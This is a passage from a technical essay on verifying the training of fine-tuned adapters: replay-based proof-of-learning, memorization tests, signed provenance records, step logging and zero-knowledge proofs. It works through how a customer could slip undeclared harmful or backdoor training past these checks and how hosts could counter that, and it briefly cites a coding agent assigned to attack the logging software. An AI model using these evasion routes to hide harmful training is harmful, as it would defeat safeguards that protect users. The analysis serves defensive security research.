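- They synthesized new data. Getting closer to the target and fitting the data usually pulled in opposite directions.
- They changed the update rule. The distance shrank steadily but was still large after as much computation as honest training.

Whether a low-compute method exists is an open problem in learning theory. These results also come from runs with new random starting weights, which end far apart. Two ResNet-20 models that differed only in starting weights and data order ended about 71 units apart, although each model's weight vector was only about 55 units long. Customers who fine-tune all start from the same public base model, and the harmful adapter is presumably much nearer to the harmless one. I would not assume that the failure to steer a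 ResNet across that distance carries over to fine-tuning.

### Different data for the same weights

In Jia and colleagues' protocol, the trainer submits hashes of the data together with the finished transcript. The hashes prevent later changes to the data, but a forger who already knew the weights could have chosen data to match them before submitting the hashes.

This matters because a training step uses the average gradient over its batch, and many different batches can have nearly the same average, just as different examples could move the toy model to 0.2. Fang and colleagues note that researchers had already worked on reconstructing the updates between two known points of one training run. Choi and colleagues describe how others forged transcripts for small neural networks to support false claims about the training set. That is closer to a host's situation than a stolen ResNet is, because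 a dishonest customer knows both the base model and the final weights.

The trick is harder when the forger has to choose the data before knowing the weights. In the toy model, a second step moves the weight from 0.2 to 0.38 on $x = 1$, $y = 2$, but only to 0.32 on $x = 2$, $y = 1$, so a substitute that matches at one point of the run stops matching at the next.

### Repairs for each failure

Most of the repairs below come from Fang et al. and Choi et al. The exceptions are random extra checks, which Jia et al. had already suggested, and prescribed settings, which a verifier can demand only if it has power over the trainer.

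| Failure | Repair | What the repair leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny invented movements fit inside a fixed tolerance | Divide the error by the size of the movement | How tight the tolerance can be without rejecting honest runs |
| The trainer steers which segments the verifier replays | Pick extra segments at random after the transcript arrives; run a cheap test on all segments | A single bad segment can escape both |
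| The trainer chooses data to fit known weights | Derive the data order and the random start from a hash of the dataset | Extra data that the trainer never declares |
| The trainer invents checkpoints without training | Test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data just before it | Extra data that the trainer never declares |
| The trainer reports convenient settings | Prescribe the settings | Secret departures from them |

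Choi and colleagues measure the error relative to the average of the recorded movement and the verifier's own movement:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} < \epsilon$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are neighboring checkpoints, $\hat{W}_i$ is the result of the replay, and $\epsilon$ is the new tolerance. In the toy example, the honest segment now has an error of 0.6% and the forged one an error of 133%. Fang and colleagues proposed a similar threshold and proved that it also limits the angle between the recorded step and the real one. They also proved that a smallest possible tolerance exists for any chosen rate of accepting honest steps, but nobody knows how to calculate it because nobody has an exact model of the noise.

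To fix the data order, the trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes with a random number $s_{rand}$, and hashes the result to get a seed:

$$s = H(h_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_a \,\|\, s_{rand})$$

Here $h_i$ is the hash of example $i$, and the double bars join the strings end to end. A public algorithm turns the seed into the starting weights and the order in which the run uses the examples, so changing one bit of one example changes both. A forger who wants to fit data to known weights would therefore have to find a dataset whose hash produces an order that works. Choi and colleagues know of no method for making examples that push the weights in a chosen direction regardless of when the run uses them, but they do not rule one out.

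The trainer picks the 32-bit number $s_{rand}$ so it can run several experiments on the same data. This gives a dishonest trainer about 4.3 billion data orders to choose from. A host can remove this choice by picking the number itself after it receives the dataset. The method needs at least two checkpoints per epoch, because the verifier can only tell which segment of the run used an example. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which generates training data during the run.

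### Testing for fresh memories

Replaying every segment is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that a verifier can apply to all of them. They based it on models' short-lived memorization of recent training data. They define the memorization of an example $d$ by weights $W$ as the average loss on held-out examples minus the loss on $d$:

$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d'}[L(d', W)] - L(d, W)$$

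The verifier samples examples that the trainer says it used between two checkpoints and computes $M$ on them at several checkpoints. If the transcript is true, $M$ should jump at the checkpoint right after training on those examples and then slowly decline.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The jump appeared where expected, and it also appeared in Pythia, a family of models whose developers have published the exact order of the training data. It was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights than in one with 70 million, and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. With a 1% sample of the examples, the new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the training run.

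The test can also put an upper limit on how much declared data the trainer skipped. Suppose 10% of held-out examples show a jump below some cutoff. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so if only 2% of declared examples fall below the cutoff, the trainer can have skipped at most 20% of the declared examples.

Choi and colleagues then simulated several kinds of cheating:

| Simulated cheating | Memorization test | Other evidence |
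|---|---|---|
| Switching to another run after the ninth checkpoint | Memory of earlier data stops abruptly | Large jump in the weights |
| Inventing checkpoints to hide such a jump | No sign of training on the declared data | Validation loss looks normal |
| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | Differs from honest training, even at 5% | Replay should confirm it |
| Adding 50% more web text to one segment | No difference | Larger movement; replay does not match |
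| Adding 5% of GitHub code to one segment | No difference | Larger movement; replay does not match |

The last two rows are the ones a host cares about. The memorization test fails there, as Liu and Sharma also observed, because it covers only declared examples. Replay exposed both additions, including the smaller one of about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the whole run. But Choi and colleagues put each addition into a single segment, where it made the weights move noticeably farther than in neighboring segments, so the verifier could tell which segment to check. They concede that their methods miss modest additions confined to a few segments and therefore cannot find inserted backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers). The methods also miss small direct edits to the weights, and a trainer might hide a larger movement by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

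### Checks that do without the training data

Choi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their tools caught all known forgeries from the proof-of-learning literature. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) still described the weakness of replay-based schemes as unfixed. The disagreement is probably partly about standards. Choi and colleagues call their methods heuristics and claim no proof, while Chang and colleagues object to schemes whose security rests on intuition and experiments.

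Some schemes skip replay and check whether the statistics of the recorded checkpoints look like those of honest training. Chang and colleagues broke that approach by slightly modifying a known attack. They sorted the forgeries that existing schemes miss into two types: those that misstate the training algorithm and those that fabricate the data. They argue that realistic training data cannot be recovered from the forged history in either case.

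Their own scheme builds on this. The verifier generates artificial data that would move the weights along the recorded path, trains new models on that data, and measures their accuracy on real test data. If several parties claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim whose newly trained models are most accurate. They report that the scheme resisted the attacks that had broken earlier ones.

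This is a sensible way to decide between an owner and a thief, but a host has only one claimant to assess. The customer with the 200 harmful examples also has a genuine training history, nearly all of it from the 50,000 harmless examples. Artificial data that reproduces this history should look realistic too, so I see no reason to expect the scheme to expose the extra 25 steps.

### A host as the verifier

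The host has advantages over a court settling an ownership dispute. It holds the declared dataset and its hash, and it has its own copy of the base model, so it doesn't need to test the starting weights or ask for a chain of earlier transcripts. It can publish the training program and settings, choose $s_{rand}$ after screening, and decide which segments to replay after the transcript arrives. These measures deal with data the customer picked to fit the weights, convenient settings, and steering. Timestamps matter much less because nobody else is claiming the adapter.

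But the customer is also in a better position than a thief. Jia and colleagues assumed that the forger doesn't know the trainer's batches, seeds or starting weights. The customer knows all of them, so it can follow the declared run and slip in the extra steps instead of forging a history from scratch.

If the host asks for a checkpoint every 250 steps, the 6,250 declared steps divide into 25 segments. Adapter checkpoints take little storage. A rank-8 adapter covering 128 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 8.4 million numbers and takes up 17 MB at half precision. To resume training, the host also needs the two running averages that many optimizers keep for each weight, which brings the 25 checkpoints to about 1.3 GB. If the customer had trained all 8 billion weights, the 25 checkpoints would take up about 1.2 TB.

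Now the customer has to decide where to put the 25 undeclared steps. The relative error that a replay would show depends on how consistently the declared steps point in one direction. If all 250 steps of a segment push the same way, they move the adapter by 250 step lengths. If their directions are unrelated, they move it by only about 16, the square root of 250. A real run falls somewhere in between. Assuming that all steps are equally long and that later steps neither amplify nor cancel the extra ones, the numbers are:

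| Placement of the 25 extra steps | Relative error if steps align | Relative error if steps are unrelated | Chance that replaying 5 random segments includes an altered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one segment | 10% | 32% | 20% |
| One in each segment | 0.4% | 6% | 100% |

If the customer puts all the extra steps in one segment, replaying that segment should expose them, but the host probably won't replay it. The weights would move more in that segment, though, which might reveal it, as it did in Choi and colleagues' experiments. If the customer spreads the steps out, the host will certainly replay an altered segment, but the error may be too small to notice. The extra steps may be larger than average, since a model that refuses harmful requests will have a high loss on examples of compliance. The customer can offset this by using a lower learning rate for them.

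Whether the check catches both versions depends on the honest error of a 250-step segment of adapter training. If it is 0.1%, the host can set a tolerance of 0.2% and catch both. If it is 5%, the spread-out version could well pass. We can't infer this error from Jia and colleagues' figures, which come from image classifiers trained from random weights. Those figures also divide the error by the distance between unrelated models, which is probably far larger than the distance between two adapters for one base model. A host would have to measure the honest error for each combination of base model, hardware and settings it wants to accept.

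If the host replayed all 25 segments, a customer could no longer gamble on one going unchecked, but the host would still have to allow a tolerance for noise. Every replay starts from a recorded checkpoint, so honest noise doesn't build up over the run. The customer's deviations don't build up in the host's measurements either, although they do build up in the adapter. A customer who stays just inside the tolerance in every segment, always deviating in the same direction, could end up about 25 tolerances away from the honest result. Replaying every segment also means repeating every declared training step, so the host could have trained the adapter itself with the same compute.

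## Signed manifests and signed training logs

A signed manifest is a short file in which the customer lists the hashes of the base model, the dataset and the finished weights, and signs the list. Checking it takes far less computing than replaying the training run. A signed training log takes more computing than a manifest but provides more evidence, because software on the customer's machine records every step and replays some of them during training.

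### What the host can check in a manifest

For the adapter in the running example, a manifest might have these entries:

| Entry | What the host can check | What rests on the customer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the adapter | It matches the uploaded file | Nothing |
| Hash of the dataset | It matches the hash from screening | Training used this dataset |
| Hash of the base model | It matches the host's own copy | Training started from this model |
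| Hash of the training program | It matches the program the host published | This program did the training |

A customer who added the 25 undeclared steps can sign the same statements as an honest customer, and the signature will be just as valid. The manifest has no entry stating that no other data influenced the weights. The customer could add one, but the host could not check it.

### Signing a model

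The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops shared security tools for open-source software, has a standard format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signer lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list. The signature goes into a separate file, so the method works with any model format. The recipient recomputes the hashes from the files on disk, and the check fails if any hash doesn't match.

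One signed manifest can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. Listing a dataset and an adapter together shows that the signer grouped them, not that the adapter was trained on the dataset. Fields for training-data sources and hardware were planned but not yet included when the format came out in June 2025.

Someone who steals a signing key can sign malicious models in the owner's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys. In the process that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, the training software identifies itself or its developer to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, so a company can notice when an insider signs a model in its name. Anyone can still verify the signature after the certificate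 expires.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, tried signing models with no extra work for the uploader. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the site signed each model during upload, using the uploader's identity. This protects people who download the model from tampering and impersonation, but the signed record begins only after training has ended.

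*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signatures for three types of claim. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash, a provenance claim names the process and inputs that made the model, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score. For all three, the recipient decides which signers to trust, and a signer who makes a false claim loses that trust afterwards.

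A recipient can verify an integrity claim by recomputing the hash, but can check only who made a provenance claim. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the signing software's package page, is therefore too optimistic about provenance when it states that users can check for themselves that such claims "are true".

Losing trust is a weak penalty for a customer who can open a new account, so a manifest is stronger evidence if someone else signs it. For example, if a customer fine-tunes an adapter through a host that screens training files, that host knows which data it used. It could sign a manifest for the adapter, and a second host could accept the upload based on that signature.

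### Content Credentials for models

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for recording where photographs and videos came from. Its records, called Content Credentials, list the files used to make a new file as its ingredients. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same idea to models. A fine-tuned model or LoRA adapter has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. If the developer saves checkpoints during training, each one can list the previous checkpoint and the training data. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, the running example would have a chain of 25 signed records leading from the base model to the adapter.

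The chain is more detailed than a single manifest, but the customer signs every link. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that Content Credentials show only whether provenance data is well-formed and untampered, not whether it is true. C2PA also lets recipients trust a file that was changed without an update to its record, as long as they trust whoever signed the latest record. That rule is sensible for a photograph, but a host can't use it because the unrecorded change might be the 25 undeclared steps.

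*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is more ambitious but has the same weakness. It links signed records for the training data, the weights, quantized copies, the deployment and individual outputs. The training-data record includes the Merkle root of all documents and the number of documents that the developer's screening flagged. In Sharif's sample record that number is zero, and the only evidence for it is the developer's signature.

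### Public logs

A customer could show different manifests to different hosts. This is easier to discover with a transparency log, a public list that people can add to but from which nobody can secretly remove anything. The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. If the operator later deletes or edits an entry, the new root is inconsistent with the old one, and anyone who kept the old root can show that the log was altered.

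Suppose a customer uploads the same adapter to two hosts and declares a different dataset to each. If both manifests are in the log, either host can find the contradiction by searching for the adapter's hash. But the customer can prevent this by slightly changing one weight before the second upload, which gives the file a new hash.

The operator of a log does not normally check whether its entries are true. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2023), a draft design for such logs in any supply chain, has the service check the signer's identity and whether the entry meets the service's registration policy. An undeclared training run does not appear in the log, because nobody submits an entry for it.

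*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework from Intel Labs, combines C2PA records with a log built on Sigstore's. The training code runs in a TEE, and a program alongside it hashes every file that enters or leaves each stage, from data preparation to deployment. The program, rather than the trainer, then signs a record with a key that the TEE generates. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through any number of stages.

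Atlas suits a host better than plain signing because Spoczynski and colleagues expect some producers to leave things out of their declarations on purpose. In their preliminary measurements, training took less than 8% longer with Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs, one with the language model BERT and one with a model that ranks search results. They argue that the design is secure but do not report an attempt to cheat it. Whether an Atlas record is true depends on the hardware, which they note did not yet fully cover GPUs.

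### A record for every training step

Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses (September 2026) is designed to let researchers show that a published model came from the stated training run without repeating the full run. The trainer wraps the training step in the software, which logs the run as it proceeds and can stream the log to the verifier. Training Witnesses replays randomly chosen steps and needs no special hardware.

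The log opens with hashes of the starting weights and of the update program, along with a nonce, which is a random number that the verifier issues for a single attempt. The software then writes one record per training step:

1. Before the step, it records fingerprints of the weights and of the optimizer's running averages, as well as hashes of the batch.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and running averages.
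3. It computes a random number from the nonce, the previous record and the fingerprints it has just written. If the number is at or below the check rate $p$, it replays the step.
4. In a replay, it runs the declared update program on the same inputs. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, all the running averages and one randomly chosen weight with what the trainer's own step produced.
5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous record.

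The trainer must commit to the result of a step before the software decides whether to replay it. Changing a record in the chain would change the hash in the next record, and so on to the end of the log. The software signs each record with a new key, derived from the previous one by a one-way function, so someone who steals the key for step 500 cannot re-sign step 400.

Replaying a step immediately on the same machine avoids most of the rounding noise that made tolerances necessary in proof-of-learning. Recording every step also makes a hidden step easier to detect. Under the earlier assumptions for the running example, one hidden step causes a relative error of 0.4% to 6% when the record covers a 250-step segment, and 67% to 83% when it covers only one declared step.

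Liu and Sharma's size limit on the update program makes sense for training from scratch, where the corpus is far too large to hide in the program. But ten harmful examples fit into a few kilobytes, so a host should still insist on its own program. They also leave the verifier to inspect the starting weights, which a host can do exactly for an adapter.

### Fingerprints of weights and data

Hashing billions of weights at every step would slow training down, so Liu and Sharma first compress them. They multiply each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns, then hash the product:

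$$r = \theta Q$$

The columns of $Q$ are orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each column gives a weighted sum of all the rows of $\theta$.

Suppose a row has weights 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and $Q$ has a single column with three equal entries. The fingerprint is then the sum of the weights, 0.6, times a constant. Changing 0.2 to 0.3 changes the sum, so the verifier would notice, but also changing 0.5 to 0.4 brings the sum back to 0.6. With one column, a cheater therefore has to change at least two weights in a row to keep the fingerprint the same, and with $l$ columns, at least $l + 1$. For a matrix with 4,096 columns and a $Q$ with 41, the cheater has to change at least 42 weights, about 1%, in every row they touch.

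Each row can still change in 4,055 independent directions without affecting the fingerprint, so a replay also compares one randomly chosen weight. The more weights the cheat has changed, the more likely this weight is to be one of them.

The projection works poorly for adapters. At rank 8, the matrix $B$ has only eight columns, so at the same 1% setting $Q$ would have one column, and a cheater could alter just two weights in the same row so that their changes cancel out in the projection. But a rank-8 adapter is only about 17 MB, so the software could hash all of it at every step.

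The software computes two kinds of hash for the data: an ordinary cryptographic hash of the whole batch, and a rolling hash of every run of $L$ consecutive tokens. For example, with $L = 3$, base 10 and the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1, the first window's hash is 314. To get the next one, the software drops the 3, shifts the remaining digits and adds the new token, which gives 141. (A real system uses a large base and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.) A verifier who has a text can compute its window hashes and look for them in the log, even if the text is in the middle of a batch.

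When the verifier has the model and the training data, Liu and Sharma claim protection against both the use of undeclared data and false claims that a sample was left out. If the data stay private and the verifier has only the final model, they claim protection only against undeclared data. A host could then look up harmful texts it already knows, but it could not screen the rest, because a hash doesn't reveal whether an unfamiliar text is harmful. A host that has screened the declared dataset is in a better position, and if it also prescribed the data order, it knows which batch belongs in each record.

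### Two ways to get a false log accepted

Liu and Sharma prove soundness separately for two cases. In one, every recorded step is genuine, but the uploaded weights are not among the checkpoints in the log, for example because the trainer trained honestly and then swapped the file. The log contains a full cryptographic hash of each released checkpoint, so the uploaded weights pass verification only if the trainer can find two sets of weights with the same hash, and the chance of that is negligible.

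In the other case, at least $k$ recorded steps do not follow from the declared program and data. If $\bar\epsilon$ is the largest chance that a single false step goes unnoticed, then

$$\Pr[\text{accept}] \le \bar\epsilon^{\,k}$$

The strength of this guarantee depends on $\bar\epsilon$. If the false step leaves incorrect running averages, any replay of the step will reveal it, because the software compares all of them. The step then escapes detection only if the software does not replay it, which has probability $1 - p$.

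A customer could instead train elsewhere, add the resulting change to the weights, and leave the running averages as they should be. If the change also lies in the directions that the fingerprint ignores, only the randomly chosen weight can expose it. Liu and Sharma's bound for this case is

$$\Pr[\text{missed}] \le 1 - p \, \frac{G}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $G$ is the smallest number that such a change must alter. If the change alters half the weights and $p$ is 1%, the chance of missing it is 99.5%. If it alters 42 weights out of 100 million, the chance is almost exactly 1. Such a small edit probably can't do much harm, but the theorem has to cover it, so the proven value of $\bar\epsilon$ is much weaker than $1 - p$.

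The customer might also make this kind of change between two steps. The fingerprints on either side would match, and replaying every step would not detect the change, because each replay would start from weights the customer had already altered. Liu and Sharma rule this out by assuming that their software keeps the weights in memory the same between steps. A log with a full hash of the adapter before and after every step would itself show the change.

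### How many steps to replay

The simplest way to train on the 200 harmful examples is to pass them through the software like any other data. The log would then list 25 batches that are not in the declared dataset, and the host would reject it. To avoid this, the customer has to make some records false. If a replay always recognizes a false record, the chance of catching the customer is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

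With 25 false records and $p$ = 1%, this gives about 22%. To reach 99%, the software has to replay about 17% of the steps. The customer can choose $k$ by deciding how to place the examples:

| Placement of the 200 harmful examples | False records | Caught at $p$ = 1% | Caught at $p$ = 17% | $p$ needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 200 declared batches | 200 | 87% | Practically always | 2.3% |
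| 25 whole batches, each hidden in its own record | 25 | 22% | 99% | 17% |
| All 25 batches hidden in one record | 1 | 1% | 17% | 99% |

The last row is the customer's best option. The host can make it riskier by asking for the adapter after every step, about 105 GB for the whole run. If all steps are equally long, the adapter appears to move 5 to 26 times as far in a record that hides 25 extra steps as in neighboring records. The customer would then have to spread out the extra steps, which increases $k$, or make them smaller, which weakens their effect.

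Replaying 17% of 6,250 steps means rerunning about 1,060 full training steps, which raises the customer's computing bill by at least 17%. Logging adds to the bill, but the increase should be small for an adapter because the software copies and hashes only the adapter and its running averages.

A dishonest customer could also keep retrying until a run passes. Liu and Sharma argue that at a 1% check rate this would take about 100 full training runs on average. That holds for runs with about 460 false records each. With 25 false records, a run passes 78% of the time, so the customer needs only 1.3 attempts on average. The nonce is supposed to prevent retries, since the verifier allows one attempt per nonce and counts an abandoned run as a rejection. But honest runs crash too, and a host that gives customers a new nonce after every crash also gives dishonest customers another try.

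### What the experiments tested

Liu and Sharma tested detection on a language model with 100 million weights. They replaced, added or removed training sequences and replayed 1% of the steps, and the detection rates matched the formula almost exactly. Their near-certain detection of poisoning does not carry over to the running example. With 1% of steps replayed, the formula gives a 99% chance of detection only at 459 false records, which would be 7% of the customer's run. Training a model from scratch usually takes many more steps, so the same share of tampering produces more false records.

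They also attacked the fingerprint directly, since anyone who reads the log can see the matrix $Q$. They adjusted the 100-million-weight model to change its output on one set of 64-token sequences while preserving its output on another. They restricted every adjustment to directions that the fingerprint should ignore and penalized any remaining change in the fingerprint. The fingerprint still changed detectably in every attempt, by more than about one part in 100,000. Trying to keep the fingerprint steady also made it harder to change the targeted outputs without damaging the others.

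This is encouraging, but it covers one method of attack on one small model. The base model in the running example has 80 times as many weights. Shifting a model's output on a few sequences is also a different task from teaching it to comply with harmful requests.

Liu and Sharma measured the overhead by training models with up to 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs. At a 1% check rate, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more GPU memory. In a short test on the smaller model, the training loss was identical with and without the software. The verifier reads the log as a stream, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the log.

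All of these runs pretrained models from random weights. Liu and Sharma reported no tests on fine-tuning or adapters.

### A secret on the customer's own machine

These guarantees hold only if the recording software does what Liu and Sharma wrote it to do, but it runs on a machine that the customer controls. The software contains the signing keys and the secret values used to choose which steps to replay. A customer who extracts them can write a log for a run that never happened, and the log will pass the host's checks. Signatures normally prevent this kind of forgery because the attacker doesn't have the key.

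Liu and Sharma hide the key with white-box cryptography, which mixes it into a program's code so that people who can read and run the program still cannot extract it. They acknowledge that this is an engineering assumption. Such techniques have a poor record. The design Liu and Sharma cite, a version of the AES cipher published in the early 2000s, was broken within a few years.

Parts of their software also share a Python interpreter with the trainer's code. Liu and Sharma guard against interference by comparing each function's code with a stored fingerprint before the function runs and by blocking operations that could alter it. They call this a best effort. Their threat model gives the trainer full user-level control of the training process, but a customer who owns the machine also controls the operating system and the GPU driver. Such a customer might modify the driver to return the first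 result again whenever the software requests a replay.

In their only direct test of the program, Liu and Sharma had the AI model Kimi K3 act as a coding agent and try to break it. The agent had the packaged software and instructions to produce a valid log for a model trained on undeclared data. It worked for eight hours and failed. Liu and Sharma did not commission a professional audit and do not claim full security. A single failed attempt is weak evidence of security, because an attacker who succeeds once can share the method, and it would work for every customer until they change the program.

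They suggest a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) as the alternative for anyone who wants a cryptographic guarantee. A zkVM runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that it ran as written, so a modified program would not yield a valid proof. Their formal argument assumes a zkVM, but they chose the obfuscated program because it is faster. The 1.19 figure therefore doesn't apply to the zkVM version, for which they report no timings.

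A zkVM hides private inputs from the verifier, but not from the customer, who runs it and can see everything inside. The customer could work out in advance which steps the software will replay, and adjust a false record until the software won't replay that step. The host can prevent this by drawing the random numbers itself. The customer would send each record as soon as the step is finished, and the host would then say whether it wants a replay.

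The host could then do the replays on its own GPUs, without the obfuscated program. For each replay, the customer would send the adapter and its running averages as they were before the step. That is about 50 MB per replay, or 53 GB for 1,060 replays. Rounding noise would return because the hardware differs, but an error of 67% or more should stand out. The host would pay for compute equal to about a sixth of the training run.

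If the host doesn't want to do that work, the customer has to prove the replays, and the proof has to cover the training step itself. If only the hashing and signing ran in the zkVM, the customer's GPU would still supply the replayed result, and the proof would show only that two sets of numbers match.

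## Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the host doesn't have to trust software on the customer's machine or happen to pick the right step to replay. The customer has to prove every step, so they can't hide the 25 undeclared ones. The drawback is the amount of computation. For a model about the size of the one in the running example, published systems take from half a minute to several minutes of GPU time per training example.

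### A training step as a list of equations

The customer first commits to the dataset, the base weights and the starting adapter. Most proof systems work with whole numbers, so the customer also converts every fraction to fixed-point form, a whole number with an agreed scale. At a scale of 100, the weight 0.2 becomes 20.

The toy model's second step, which moves the weight from 0.2 to 0.38 on the example $x = 1$, $y = 2$ with a learning rate of 0.1, then looks like this:

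| Part of the step | Equation | With the numbers filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass (prediction $p$) | $100p + r_1 = w \cdot x$ | $100 \cdot 20 + 0 = 20 \cdot 100$ |
| Error $e$ | $e = p - y$ | $-180 = 20 - 200$ |
| Backward pass (gradient $g$) | $100g + r_2 = e \cdot x$ | $100 \cdot (-180) + 0 = -180 \cdot 100$ |
| Size of the change $u$ | $100u + r_3 = \eta \cdot g$ | $100 \cdot (-18) + 0 = 10 \cdot (-180)$ |
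| New weight $w'$ | $w' = w - u$ | $38 = 20 - (-18)$ |

The factors of 100 appear because multiplying two scaled numbers scales the result twice. The remainders $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ absorb the rounding and must lie between 0 and 99, since a cheating customer could otherwise hide any error in them. The customer has to show that it knows intermediate values, called the witness, that satisfy every equation. If the customer claims a new weight of 45, no witness exists.

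A LoRA step has the same parts. The forward pass runs through the base model and the adapter, the backward pass computes the gradients for $A$ and $B$, and the update changes only $A$ and $B$. The base weights stay fixed, so one commitment to them is enough for the whole run.

Each step's proof refers to a commitment to the adapter before the step and another to the adapter after it. The second commitment must match the first one in the next step's proof. The host checks that the chain starts at a fresh adapter and ends at the uploaded one. If the customer trains on harmful data between two steps, the commitments no longer match. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the training program stays public because the verification algorithm encodes it. This suits the host, which wants to know the program anyway.

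### Sumcheck and lookups

Writing out a real training step this way would take trillions of equations. Most of them would come from matrix multiplications, where each entry of the result is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a long sum without the verifier adding it up.

Suppose the customer claims that the lists (1, 2) and (3, 4) have the product sum $1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 4 = 11$, and has committed to both lists. Each list defines a line that equals the first entry at $x = 0$ and the second at $x = 1$, so the lines are $1 + x$ and $3 + x$. The customer multiplies them to get $g(x) = x^2 + 4x + 3$ and sends this polynomial to the host. The host checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11$. Then it picks a random number, say 5, and asks the customer to open both commitments there, which means proving what values the committed lines take at 5.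 The values are 6 and 8, and their product, 48, matches $g(5)$.

A customer who claimed 12 would have to send a different polynomial, such as $x^2 + 5x + 3$, which gives 53 at 5. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the false claim passes only if the host picks one of them. In real systems, the host picks from about $2^{254}$ numbers. For longer lists, each round of the protocol halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The host can also use a random choice to reduce a claim about all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix product to a single sum of 4,096 terms.

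Sumcheck suits addition and multiplication but not the curved functions that a language model applies between matrix multiplications. For those, the customer and the host agree on a table of all allowed inputs and their outputs, and the customer proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tables with 65,536 entries. Some functions take too wide a range of inputs for one table, so *zkLoRA* splits each exponent into five pieces, looks up each piece, and multiplies the results.

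Checking the pairs one by one would be slow. Suppose the allowed values are 1, 2 and 3, and the customer used 2, 2 and 3. The customer commits to how often it used each value (0, 2 and 1 times), and the host then picks a random number, say 10. The customer proves that

$$\frac{1}{10+2} + \frac{1}{10+2} + \frac{1}{10+3} = \frac{2}{10+2} + \frac{1}{10+3}$$

A forbidden value such as 5 would add $1/15$ to the left side. The customer can't adjust the counts to compensate, because they committed to the counts before learning the random number.

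Both checks need random numbers that the customer cannot predict. To avoid going back and forth with the host, the customer can compute them by hashing everything it has sent so far. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later, so the original trainer of a downloaded adapter could distribute a proof with the weights.

Liao and colleagues put the chance that a false step passes at roughly the number of checks divided by the number of possible random values. Even with a trillion lookups in a step, the chance is about 1 in $10^{64}$, provided nobody can break the commitments. A customer gains nothing by concentrating cheating in one step or by trying again, unlike with the random replays in Training Witnesses.

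### Folding thousands of proofs into one

Checking a proof is a computation, so the customer can prove that it checked two proofs and that both passed. Combining proofs in pairs this way reduces 6,250 step proofs to one in 13 rounds. The final proof also has to show that the commitments of neighboring steps match.

Liao and colleagues' system outputs a separate set of proofs for every step instead of folding them. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitments alone come to 183 MB, so the 50,000 examples in the running example could need about 9 TB.

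*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses folding to combine the step proofs into one proof per epoch and then one for the run. It reports a final proof of 4 to 6 MB that takes under 200 milliseconds to check. It also proves that each batch came from a committed dataset in the declared order.

### Why proving costs so much more than computing

GPUs are fast at AI work because they have circuits that multiply numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, which a GPU must split into pieces and process on its slower integer units.

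The witness is also much larger than the model. In ordinary training, the GPU discards most intermediate results after using them, but a prover has to account for all of them, along with every gradient and table lookup. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The weights take up about 14 GB at half precision. The step fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

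The prover must then commit to all this data and later open the commitments at random points. Xia and colleagues found that opening the commitments to the fixed base weights took about 11.5 seconds per step for the 7-billion-weight model, regardless of input length. The work on intermediate values grew with the input. Opening commitments took 47% of the proving time at 64 tokens and 26% at 2,048 tokens.

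Better engineering is unlikely to make proving much faster soon. Xia and colleagues applied four changes to zkLLM, a prover for inference (running a finished model), but its proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some changes cancelled out others. Chips built for proving might help more, but of the 20 accelerator designs Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tried on a machine-learning model or circuit, and all three used small image networks.

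### From logistic regression to language models

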